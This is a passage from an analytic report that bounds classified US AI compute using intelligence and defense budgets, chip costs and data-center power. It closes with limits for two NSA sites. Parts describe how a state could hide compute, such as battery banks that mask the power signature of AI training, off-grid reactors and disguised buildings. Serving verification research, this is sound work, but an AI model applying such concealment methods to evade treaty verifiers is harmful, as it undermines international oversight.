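The United States funds intelligence through two programs. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) covers strategic intelligence at agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) covers intelligence that supports military operations. The government publishes only the total for each program, called the topline, and keeps the contents of the budget secret. A 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the NIP topline within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, according to the director's office (ODNI). No law requires the same for the MIP, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed totals going back to 2007.

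Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives the NIP's total for that year. The MIP received $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) Most of the earlier MIP totals below come from ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The 2027 requests come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

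| Fiscal year | NIP, $ billion | MIP, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The 2027 request would raise the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) budget by 62%, or $19 billion, in one year. The department's only explanation is that the figure matches the Secretary of War's strategic priorities. The increase could pay for a great deal of computing or for something else entirely, but little of it could pay for chips that are running by the end of 2026.

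Members of Congress see more of the intelligence budget than the public does. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the topline for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) and leaves the detail to a classified annex. The public parts of recent intelligence bills mention AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the House version for 2027 adds investment in AI, but does not give an amount.

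The two programs also leave out a good deal of secret spending. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*, relaying the trade outlet Breaking Defense, notes that the MIP omits some drones and other equipment whose main purpose is not intelligence. Secret weapons programs are funded through the Pentagon's procurement and research accounts, in lines that give only an amount and a name like "Classified Programs". An analyst can't simply add those lines to the toplines, because most NIP money also sits inside the defense budget and the same dollar may appear in both. For example, the Air Force's budget has for years included tens of billions of dollars that go straight to other agencies.

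The safe starting point for an upper limit is the whole national defense budget. The White House (2026) puts it at about $1 trillion for fiscal 2026 and requests $1.5 trillion for 2027.

The Pentagon's unclassified budget lines for AI are a poor guide to its chip purchases. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. An agency could buy a large cluster of accelerators under a heading such as information technology or mission support. The AI lines show where the Pentagon's interest is growing, but they can't provide an upper limit on what it buys in secret.

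### What an H100e costs

The cost of computing is easier to estimate than the government's spending on it, since the government buys from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. About $26 billion of that goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to the land, the building and its utilities. Dividing this cost by the number of H100e a gigawatt supports gives the full cost of one installed H100e. The table shows the results for four of the largest sites Epoch AI tracks.

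| Site | H100e | IT power, MW | Full cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | $30,700 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | $31,400 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 | $32,300 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | $48,200 |

The first three sites use mostly Nvidia chips and have similar figures. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and its figure is higher partly because Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every kind of hardware, which makes chips that do less arithmetic per watt look more expensive. Amazon probably paid much less than $48,200. According to Epoch AI's comparison of chip prices, Trainium2 provides more than four times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

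The stockbroker Bernstein reached a similar cost by a different method. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein's estimate of $5.9 million per rack of Blackwell chips, including the rack's share of the building. A rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, so the cost is around $32,800 per H100e. Nvidia's figure is higher, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, but Bernstein thought Nvidia was referring to later chips.

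Epoch AI's current cost estimate is lower than its earlier $44 billion per gigawatt mainly because it uses a different measure of power, not because costs have dropped. The earlier figure was per gigawatt of server power, while the current one is per gigawatt of IT power, which is about 14% larger because it includes other equipment. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, almost exactly the current estimate.

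The cost of an H100e has fallen because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. CoreWeave's 2024 figure of 1,472 watts per chip implies about $56,000 for an installed H100 at Epoch's cost per watt. By that measure, the same capacity on Blackwell chips costs a little over half that.

An upper limit should assume a price below $31,000, because someone hiding chips may pay less than the full cost or pay part of it from another account. The chip alone costs much less. Epoch's representative price for an H100 in 2025 is $26,000, and its newest Blackwell model, the GB300, gives 2.33 times the performance per dollar, or about $11,200 per H100e. (Epoch's price comparison also counts arithmetic in shorter number formats, so the 8-bit cost may be somewhat higher.) Google's TPUv6e costs only $4,400 per H100e, but no agency could count on paying as little as Google does.

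Prices are also still falling. Epoch finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, the chip price per H100e will fall from $11,200 at the end of 2025 to $7,500 at the end of 2026. But chips need servers to run, and Bernstein's figures for the rack's computing hardware suggest that the server and its links add at least a quarter to the price of the chips. That brings the cost back to nearly $10,000, a reasonable floor for an agency that already has a building with power. At that price, $1 billion buys about 100,000 H100e, compared with about 32,000 at the full cost of $31,000.

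### From toplines to chips

These prices turn one year of spending into the following numbers of H100e.

| Share spent on AI computing | Intelligence ($109 billion), full cost | Intelligence, $10,000 each | All defense ($1 trillion), full cost | All defense, $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 million | 10.9 million | 32 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 350,000 | 1.1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
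| 1% | 35,000 | 110,000 | 320,000 | 1 million |

The top right figure comes closest to a true limit, since the government can hardly spend more than its whole defense budget on secret computing. But it is nearly useless because it is so high. One hundred million H100e is about five times all the AI chips that Epoch counts as sold through 2025, and buying that much would leave no defense money for anything else. The 100% figures for intelligence are tighter but less reliable as limits, because money for secret computing can also come from outside the two intelligence programs.

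Moving down a row cuts the limit to a tenth. The move depends on a judgment about how much of an agency's money is already committed to people, satellites, aircraft and buildings, and nothing in the published budget justifies it.

Budget growth gives that judgment some support. Combined intelligence appropriations rose by $9.4 billion between fiscal 2023 and 2026, without adjusting for inflation. Spending 10% of the 2026 total on AI computing would take $10.9 billion, so unless the agencies were already spending heavily on it in 2023, they would have had to use all of the growth and cut other programs. They could have done that, but some of the officials who lost funding would probably have complained to Congress or the press.

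*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. Secretly buying an equivalent machine would have taken about 7% of that year's combined intelligence appropriations.

### What the 2013 leak adds

The public has seen a breakdown of the NIP's budget once in recent decades. In August 2013, the *Washington Post* published parts of the fiscal year 2013 request, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The request totaled $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA, and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites. Those three agencies accounted for 68% of the total.

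The *Post* also divided the request by purpose. Roughly half was for collecting information, and only about a tenth was for processing it, the category that would probably include most large computers.

An analyst could argue that much of the total intelligence budget was never available for computers, because money for salaries and for satellites under construction is hard to divert. The codebreaking program that includes the NSA employed around 35,000 people. At a guessed $150,000 each per year, they would have cost about $5 billion, nearly half of that program's budget. If processing still receives about a tenth of the National Intelligence Program (NIP), spending 10% of today's NIP on AI accelerators would use up the entire processing budget.

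But the leak is 13 years old, and AI has changed what agencies would want to buy. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region the year after the leak, so the 2013 figures predate most of the rented computing. They also leave out the MIP, for which Congress appropriated another $19.2 billion that year, according to ODNI. The 2013 figures show that 10% would be a radical change from past practice, but that change may have happened since.

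### How spending escapes the method

Dividing one year's budget by a purchase price can badly understate the number of chips an agency can use, mainly because the government can rent chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler's data center costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, with the price of the hardware and building spread over their working lives. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that comes to about $6,900 a year per H100e. An agency with $1 billion could buy 32,000 H100e at full cost, or rent about 145,000 for a year from a company that charged only its costs.

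A landlord would charge a profit on top of the annual cost, which depends on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch's estimate for a one-gigawatt site falls from $8.5 billion a year to about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years, and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. An agency that rents computing would usually pay from operating funds, which can also cover fuel and repairs, so an analyst who checked only procurement lines would miss the spending.

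Chips bought in 2024 are probably still running in 2026, so the analyst has to add up several years of spending. The Pentagon also generally has three years to commit the procurement money that Congress gives it, so a 2024 appropriation could buy chips in 2026 at 2026 prices. Purchases may therefore rise suddenly without a sudden rise in the topline beforehand.

Companies can also build capacity with their own money and charge agencies for it later. Amazon announced its government AI plan in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing for US Government* (2025), and describes the up to $50 billion as its own investment. None of it is a government appropriation, so federal budgets will show only what agencies later pay to use the capacity.

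Amazon's plan has an ordinary cost for commercial data centers. It comes to $38.5 billion per gigawatt ($50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts), almost the same as Epoch's estimate. This suggests that the 1.3-gigawatt figure is for IT power and that secrecy adds little to the planned cost. Amazon says it will offer both Trainium and Nvidia chips. The 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1 million H100e with Trainium chips at New Carlisle's current ratio of compute to power, or 1.6 million with Nvidia chips at Abilene's ratio.

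At Epoch's annual cost, Amazon would need to collect about $11 billion a year to break even, or roughly 10% of the combined intelligence toplines for 2026. Some of that would come from agencies doing unclassified work in GovCloud, and "up to $50 billion" doesn't commit Amazon to spending the full amount. Still, Amazon knows its secret customers well and seems to think they could become very large buyers of AI computing, which makes a 10% share easier to believe for later in the decade. It is much weaker evidence for the end of 2026, because construction was only due to begin that year and, as MeriTalk noted, Amazon gave no locations or detailed schedule.

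The main defense bill may not include all the money for classified compute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers $1,072.7 billion but excludes military construction and nuclear weapons programs, which Congress funds through other bills. Those bills could fund a new building for a secret cluster or a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes another $350 billion in "mandatory" funding, almost all of it outside the main defense bill, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

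Contractors make AI compute spending even harder to find in the budget. A firm that designs a secret aircraft may rent accelerators in Amazon's Secret Cloud and recover the cost in the price of the aircraft. The budget would then not list the compute separately, and might not list the aircraft either. An upper limit based on the two intelligence toplines does not cover most of these cases, but one based on the full $1 trillion does, because the money still has to come from somewhere in the defense budget.

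### How large an open national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates what the United States could build if it made AI a national project and didn't need to hide it. It bases the budget on the peak of the Apollo moon program, when NASA received about 0.8% of US economic output. The same share today would be $244 billion a year. Spending that much for three years would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s at the paper's assumed price, if 80% went to hardware and each year's dollar bought 30% more performance than the last.

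They made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI chips. If the project took over most of the country's computing capacity, it would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that could support a training run of up to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several hundred times the largest run at the time they wrote. Their estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts assumes large gains in efficiency and scales the power down for chips that are only partly busy. At Abilene's current ratio of power to H100e, 27 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts.

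This is a ceiling for open mobilization, and a secret program couldn't come close to it. The annual cost is more than twice the combined intelligence toplines for 2026. The larger estimate also depends on pooling private companies' chips, which their customers and shareholders would notice within days. Berg and Ho suggest securing enough electricity through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders ahead of others. Every supplier and utility that received such an order would learn that something large was under way. Berg and Ho leave the project's level of secrecy open, so these obstacles to secrecy don't make their calculation wrong.

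A secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be harder to hide than the original was. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the economy, or about $122 billion a year in today's terms, and most members of Congress didn't know its purpose. But it operated during a world war, with press censorship, and it built its own factories to make materials that nobody else was buying. A secret AI project would need the same chips as the world's largest companies, from manufacturers that report their revenue every quarter. According to Epoch's data, worldwide spending on AI chips was about $196 billion in 2025, so a new customer spending more than $100 billion a year would have pushed prices up or left other buyers short.

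### China's disputed total

Even China's total defense spending is uncertain. Its government announced a defense budget of about $231 billion for 2024, but the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power put actual spending at $330 billion to $450 billion. Some American analysts have given much higher estimates. They disagree about what to count, since China pays for some military research and paramilitary forces from other budgets, and about how to convert yuan into dollars, since soldiers and equipment cost less in China. The CIA had similar trouble estimating Soviet military spending.

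China publishes no total for intelligence spending comparable to that of the US National Intelligence Program, so an analyst would have to guess intelligence's share of a disputed defense total. The price of chips is also uncertain, because a Chinese agency might buy smuggled Nvidia chips at a large markup or Huawei chips at a price the state has influenced.

Chip supply limits China's secret computing more tightly than money does. At $10,000 per H100e, even the official budget would buy 23 million H100e. Based on chip records, the whole country had at most about 3.6 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. Settling the dispute over the budget would therefore do almost nothing to tighten the Chinese limit. Chip supply will probably remain the better measure as long as export controls keep chips scarce there.

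### The budget limit for the United States at the end of 2026

A useful upper limit for the United States depends on a judgment about the largest plausible share of these budgets that could go to buying and renting classified AI computing. One reasonable choice is 10% of the intelligence toplines and 1% of the rest of the defense budget. For fiscal 2026, that is $10.9 billion plus $8.9 billion, or about $20 billion a year. This limit covers all such spending in a year, whichever year's appropriation funded it. It is roughly a tenth of world spending on AI chips in 2025, and would put the government's classified buyers in the same class as the largest technology companies.

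The table applies this assumption and a more modest one of $2 billion a year, which is 1% of the intelligence toplines plus 0.1% of the rest. Both columns assume that agencies bought chips until September 2026 and then spent their money on renting them. This gives the most running chips for a given annual budget, because the purchased chips stay in service and the rental money has to cover only the final months.

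| Step | $2 billion a year, ordinary costs | $20 billion a year, favoring the hider |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in fiscal 2023 and 2024 | 36,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Bought in fiscal 2025 and 2026 | 129,000 H100e | 4 million H100e |
| Rented at the end of 2026 | 290,000 H100e | 4.5 million H100e |
| Total | about 450,000 H100e | 9.5 million H100e |

In the first row, each column counts only one year's money for the two years combined, because the world spent only about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023 and a secret buyer could hardly have taken half of them. For those two years, the modest column uses the full cost of $56,000 per H100e, and the other column uses $20,000, the lowest reported price of an H100. For the next two years, the columns use $31,000 and $10,000 respectively.

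The rent in the modest column is $6,900 a year per H100e. The other column assumes a landlord who paid $10,000 per H100e for hardware and takes no profit. That landlord would have to charge about $4,400 a year to cover roughly $2,400 for the hardware, $1,300 for the building and $700 for electricity and other running costs.

The budget therefore limits the classified AI compute that the government pays for to about 9.5 million H100e, of which it could own 5 million. Unlike the limit from chip sales, this limit includes rented machines in classified cloud regions. It doesn't strictly include capacity that a company has installed in a secret region but not yet charged for, but the allowance for renting is nearly three times the largest estimate for Amazon's whole 1.3-gigawatt plan, which leaves room for a good deal of such capacity.

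This limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agencies could have spent $20 billion a year. It would roughly double if they could have spent $40 billion, and fall to about 2.4 million H100e if they could have spent at most $5 billion. The published budgets are compatible with either figure.

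## Electricity supply to a site

Electricity gives a firmer limit than spending because a data center cannot run more chips than its power supply can support, no matter how much its owner spends. American intelligence used similar reasoning in the Cold War to estimate Soviet uranium enrichment from the power supplied to the plants. This method only works if the analyst can find the site.

### From megawatts to chips

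As a formula, the conversion from power to chips is:

H100e ≤ supply power ÷ PUE ÷ kilowatts per H100e

Supply power, in kilowatts, is the most electricity that the grid and any generators on the property can deliver together. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the facility's total electricity use divided by its IT power. The last term is the IT power for one H100e, including a share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the chip. To get an upper limit, the analyst uses the highest plausible supply and the lowest plausible values for the other two terms.

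PUE matters least because it varies little. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. Epoch AI usually assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else when it calculates a site's total capacity. Both assumptions are peak values, a little above the yearly average, because cooling uses the most power on hot days and the supply has to cover those days. PUE can't fall below 1, since a building can't use less power than the computers inside it. The analyst can therefore set it to 1, which raises the limit by only 20% compared with a PUE of 1.2.

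The power needed per H100e varies much more. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 0.83 |

OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which allows a test of the conversion from power to computing capacity. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips roughly matched Nvidia's sales in each year and got 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gave 384,000 H100e and the spending method gave 506,000, so the close match for 2025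 may be partly luck.

Epoch knew fairly well which chips OpenAI rented. If all 1.9 gigawatts had gone to GB200s, the total would have been 2.3 million H100e, above the top of Epoch's interval. Someone studying a secret site knows much less about the chips inside and, to set an upper limit, has to assume they are the most efficient ones available.

The formula also assumes that every chip runs at full power. An operator could install more chips than the supply can support at full power and run them all more slowly, which usually gives more computation per watt. The site's rated capacity in H100e would then exceed the formula's limit, although the site could never use all of that capacity at once.

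### How chip generation changes the answer

In the *Google Omaha* entry of its catalog of large data centers, Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts per H100e. The site would then have 4.5 times the computing capacity and 1.7 times the power.

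A site with 100 megawatts for its computers could run about 84,000 H100e at the first ratio and 227,000 at the second. If the 100 megawatts also had to cover cooling, at a PUE of 1.2, the site could run about 70,000 and 190,000.

Both ratios are averages over chips of different ages. Every building at Omaha has 79 megawatts of IT power, so the steps in Epoch's timeline show how much compute each new building adds.

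| Building | Start of operation | H100e added | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The fifth building would hold ten times as much compute as the first on the same power. A 100-megawatt site filled with the fifth building's chips would have about 500,000 H100e, more than twice as many as at the site average of 0.44 kilowatts per H100e. These figures are partly guesswork, because Epoch infers the chips in each building from what Google was buying at the time, and the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty in May 2026.

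Google could also replace the chips in building 1 with 2028 models and raise its compute tenfold without changing the substation. The operator of a secret site could do the same, so a limit that was correct when the site opened can be far too low after a refit, and outsiders may never learn of the refit.

An analyst estimating compute at the end of 2026 can rule out chips that will not exist until 2028. The GB200 does about 1.75 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H100, and another improvement of that size would cut the power per H100e to about 0.47 kilowatts. Scher and Thiergart cite improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which is fast enough for some chips to reach that level in 2026. Omaha's projected average of 0.44 kilowatts is a reasonable floor for the end of 2026, because using it means assuming that the hider has filled the whole site with chips a full generation better than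 the GB200.

### Evidence on how much power a site can get

Large data centers usually have a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power. Epoch AI looks for substations in satellite images, along with backup generators and cooling equipment. In the United States, substations are usually outdoors, so an analyst can count the transformers and estimate their capacity from their size and the voltage of the lines. In China, operators often put the whole substation in a building. An analyst can still tell from the cables coming out that the site has a large connection, but can't see the transformers.

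Transmission lines are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that even free satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a very large data center. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from space. According to the draft treaty's commentary, it is unlikely that any large data center already runs on buried lines.

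The local utility knows more about a site's electricity supply than satellite images can show. After electrical problems at the NSA's Utah Data Center, engineers at Rocky Mountain Power analyzed their own system for the times when the NSA had reported trouble. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted the company's spokesman, who blamed equipment inside the site. So a commercial company had detailed records of the supply to a secret facility. It would not normally publish how much electricity the site uses, but a court, a regulator or a foreign spy might obtain the figure.

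Regulators and grid operators make some information about supply public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported many new data centers among its announcements of large loads in 2024. But rules for large customers do not always cover secret sites. Utah passed a law on "large load" customers in 2025, but the NSA's Utah site needs 65 megawatts, which is below the 100-megawatt threshold given in Hiatt's *Data Center Growth*.

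Generator permits are among the more detailed public records. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, because they pollute the air when they run. The permit states how many generators the site has and how large they are. Their combined capacity is often enough to power the whole site at peak demand. Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers, so the generator total is not a safe upper limit by itself.

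Permit applications can also make an estimate too high. DatacenterDynamics reported that Aligned Data Centers wanted 168 diesel generators, with 504 megawatts of capacity, for a campus in Maryland. The company received only a provisional exemption for up to 70 megawatts and pulled out. An analyst who worked from the request would have counted chips for a data center that Aligned never built. A government site may have no permit, because the Clean Air Act allows the President to exempt a federal facility if he judges that to be in the country's paramount interest.

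Federal agencies also have to report their energy use. The published figures are mostly totals for a whole department or agency, and the law lets agencies exclude buildings with a national security function from their energy targets. A total that included every secret building would put an upper limit on their combined energy use, but an outsider can't easily check whether a published total includes them all.

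A site's power capacity is best estimated by comparing several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has six sources for the capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, including the substations, the gas turbines and reports of the number of chips. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. An upper limit should use 190, which is 29% higher than Epoch's figure.

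### Why capacity exceeds use

A site's rated supply is usually higher than the power it draws, mainly because data centers keep spare capacity to avoid losing work in an outage. If a substation has three 50-megawatt transformers and is designed to keep running when one fails, the site will use at most 100 megawatts, although the transformers could carry 150. An outsider can't confirm that the operator keeps to this margin, so a strict upper limit is 150 megawatts, or the capacity of the incoming line if that is lower.

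Backup systems normally replace the grid supply when it fails, so they should not raise the limit. NSA's *Utilities Upgrade Project at Fort George G. Meade, Maryland* (2009), an environmental impact statement for the agency's headquarters, proposed a plant that would provide a "fully redundant" emergency supply. Adding that plant's capacity to the grid connection's would count the power for the same equipment twice. But if the generators can run alongside the grid for months at a time, as gas turbines can, a strict limit includes both.

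New equipment may also replace old equipment. NSA's *FY 2016 Military Construction Project Data* (2015) requests $33.7 million for work on the feeders at Fort Meade, the cables that carry power to the campus buildings. The work includes installing new feeders and removing existing ones, so the new cables are not all extra capacity.

Owners often build the supply long before they need it. WFDD, a public radio station, reported in September 2013 that the Utah Data Center was ready for its computers and that the NSA would turn on each machine as it was installed. An estimate of the site's computing based on its 65 megawatts would have been far too high at that point, though still valid as an upper limit.

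Other equipment also uses the supply. William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower, estimated that the Utah site could hold five zettabytes of data, enough for about 100 years of the world's communications. If he was roughly right, storage takes up part of the 65 megawatts. At Fort Meade, offices and older computer halls draw power from the same campus network. However, the agency could replace storage racks with accelerators, so a strict upper limit on compute is still calculated from the full supply.

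### Generating power on site

A site that generates its own electricity may never appear in a utility's records. Generating power on site used to be unusual enough to attract attention, but commercial developers now do it too because grid connections take so long. According to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026), seven data centers under construction in Utah will add 2,600 megawatts. About 1,700 megawatts of that will be off the grid or "behind the meter" (supplied by a plant on the customer's side of the utility's meter).

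Private power plants leave other traces. Gas turbines are visible from above and normally need their own air permit, and a large plant needs a pipeline or constant deliveries of fuel. Epoch AI finds that commercial sites with their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, so they still need a substation. A government that wanted to hide a site could stay off the grid and accept less reliable power.

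A nuclear reactor does not need constant fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, and they estimate that each can produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. At 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, a reactor producing 100 megawatts could run about 227,000 H100e. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it would be feasible, though not easy, for a state to secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites.

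The comparison shows that governments already know how to build compact reactors of the right size, but it is weaker evidence that one could power a secret data center soon. Most of a ship reactor's output normally turns the propellers, so engineers would have to add generators. The site would also need nuclear staff and a way to remove the heat.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several places to hide AI chips. It finds that a country could hide enough chips under the sea for a training run on 100,000 H100e, but only under demanding conditions. A mine with its own power supply would be much easier to maintain, and the owner could pass off the construction as ordinary mining. The easiest option would be an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would not stand out. At Omaha's current average, 100,000 H100e would need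 about 120 megawatts of IT power, so the building would also have to look like one that uses a lot of electricity.

### Hiding among other large loads

Many facilities draw large amounts of power day and night, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500 megawatts. Utah's ten largest data centers average about 74 megawatts, so the NSA's 65-megawatt site there would not stand out among the state's large data centers.

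A treaty verifier with the right to enter buildings could check large electricity users one by one. The draft agreement suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has been turned into a data center. An outside analyst has to distinguish the sites by other means, such as how their power use changes over time.

AI training may produce a recognizable pattern in a site's power use, which falls each time the chips pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a cycle of about one second in which the draw drops by around 30%. The draw of a 100-megawatt cluster would swing by roughly 30 megawatts every second, which a smelter's or paper mill's is unlikely to do. But an ordinary meter that records a total every 15 minutes or every hour would not show these swings.

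The paper's tests use synthetic data from a model of a data center, so they do not show that the method works on a real one. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the pattern changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. According to the paper, the pattern should be much stronger when many chips pause together.

A hider could remove the pattern with a bank of batteries or capacitors that charges during the pauses and discharges between them. For a 30-megawatt swing, the paper's timings imply that the bank would need to store only about 2 kilowatt-hours but charge at up to about 24 megawatts. Owning one would not be suspicious, since data centers may install the same equipment to protect the grid from sudden swings.

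### How many large sites there are

Nobody has a complete list of large data centers. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They warned that this was probably an undercount, because their data missed some sites in China and some that companies run for themselves. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers used more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for roughly 100 H100s.

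The 2023 estimate is out of date, but there does not seem to be a newer count with the same threshold. The closest is Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, which counts 1,360 large data centers run by hyperscale companies at the end of 2025. Those companies had 48% of the world's data center capacity, and the count excludes the data centers that held the other 52%. Synergy doesn't say how many of the 1,360 exceed 10 megawatts, but if most do, the world total is already above the top of the 2023 range.

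Epoch AI's catalog concentrates on AI sites. Epoch estimates that the catalog covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. This is far more than the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but about half the world's AI compute is still in buildings that Epoch has not examined, many of them below 100 megawatts.

### Known sites and unknown sites

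Once an analyst has found a site, each term in the formula has a fairly narrow range. Sources on the electricity supply may disagree by about 30%, setting PUE to 1 raises the limit by another 20% to 40%, and the choice of chip may change the result by a factor of two or three. The combined range is wide for a best estimate, but the result is still useful as an upper limit. For example, it can show that a 10-megawatt building does not contain 100,000 H100e in 2026.

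Site power can't limit the compute at sites that nobody has found. Total national generation is too large to give a tighter limit than the budget does. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average, and 1% of that could run about 11 million H100e in secret data centers at 0.44 kilowatts each, which is more than the budget allows. National statistics would be unlikely to reveal a missing 1%, since about 5% of the country's electricity is lost in power lines before it reaches customers.

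Searching for individual sites by their power use works only above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates electricity monitoring as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but does not list it as useful for clusters of 1,000. As chips become more efficient, clusters of a given size become harder to detect this way. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs about 15 megawatts with H100s, 8 with GB200s, and only 2 with the chips that Epoch expects at Omaha in mid-2028.

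### Two NSA sites at the end of 2026

Public records give power figures for two large American computing sites used for secret work. One is the Utah Data Center, which needs 65 megawatts and has its own substation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2013).

The other is High Performance Computing Center-2 at Fort Meade. According to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013), construction began in May 2013 and was due to finish in 2016. Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Building $860 Million Data Center in Maryland* gives it 60 megawatts of capacity, which could include cooling. Timmons Group, an engineering firm that worked on the project, describes a 60-megawatt "technical" center, which suggests that all 60 megawatts are for the computers. An upper limit should assume they are, because that allows more chips. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a page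 by the builder, Kiewit, mentions a new primary substation and extensive backup power, so a shortage of supply equipment is unlikely to lower the figure.

The table sets PUE to 1 for both sites and assumes that accelerators use all the power.

| Site | Power | If all GB200s (0.83 kW per H100e) | Upper limit (0.44 kW per H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Data Center | 65 MW | 78,000 H100e | 148,000 H100e |
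| Fort Meade, Computing Center-2 | 60 MW | 72,000 H100e | 136,000 H100e |
| Total | 125 MW | 150,000 H100e | 284,000 H100e |

These two sites therefore have enough power for at most about 284,000 H100e. The true number is probably much lower, because the NSA designed both before the AI boom and needs some of the power for storage and other computers. Cost would not have prevented the NSA from filling both sites with new hardware, which would take about $3.3 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking.

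The main weakness of this limit is that the power figures date from the sites' construction. If the NSA has since doubled the supply to both sites, the limit would double to about 570,000 H100e. Recent satellite images of the two substations could show whether it has added transformers.

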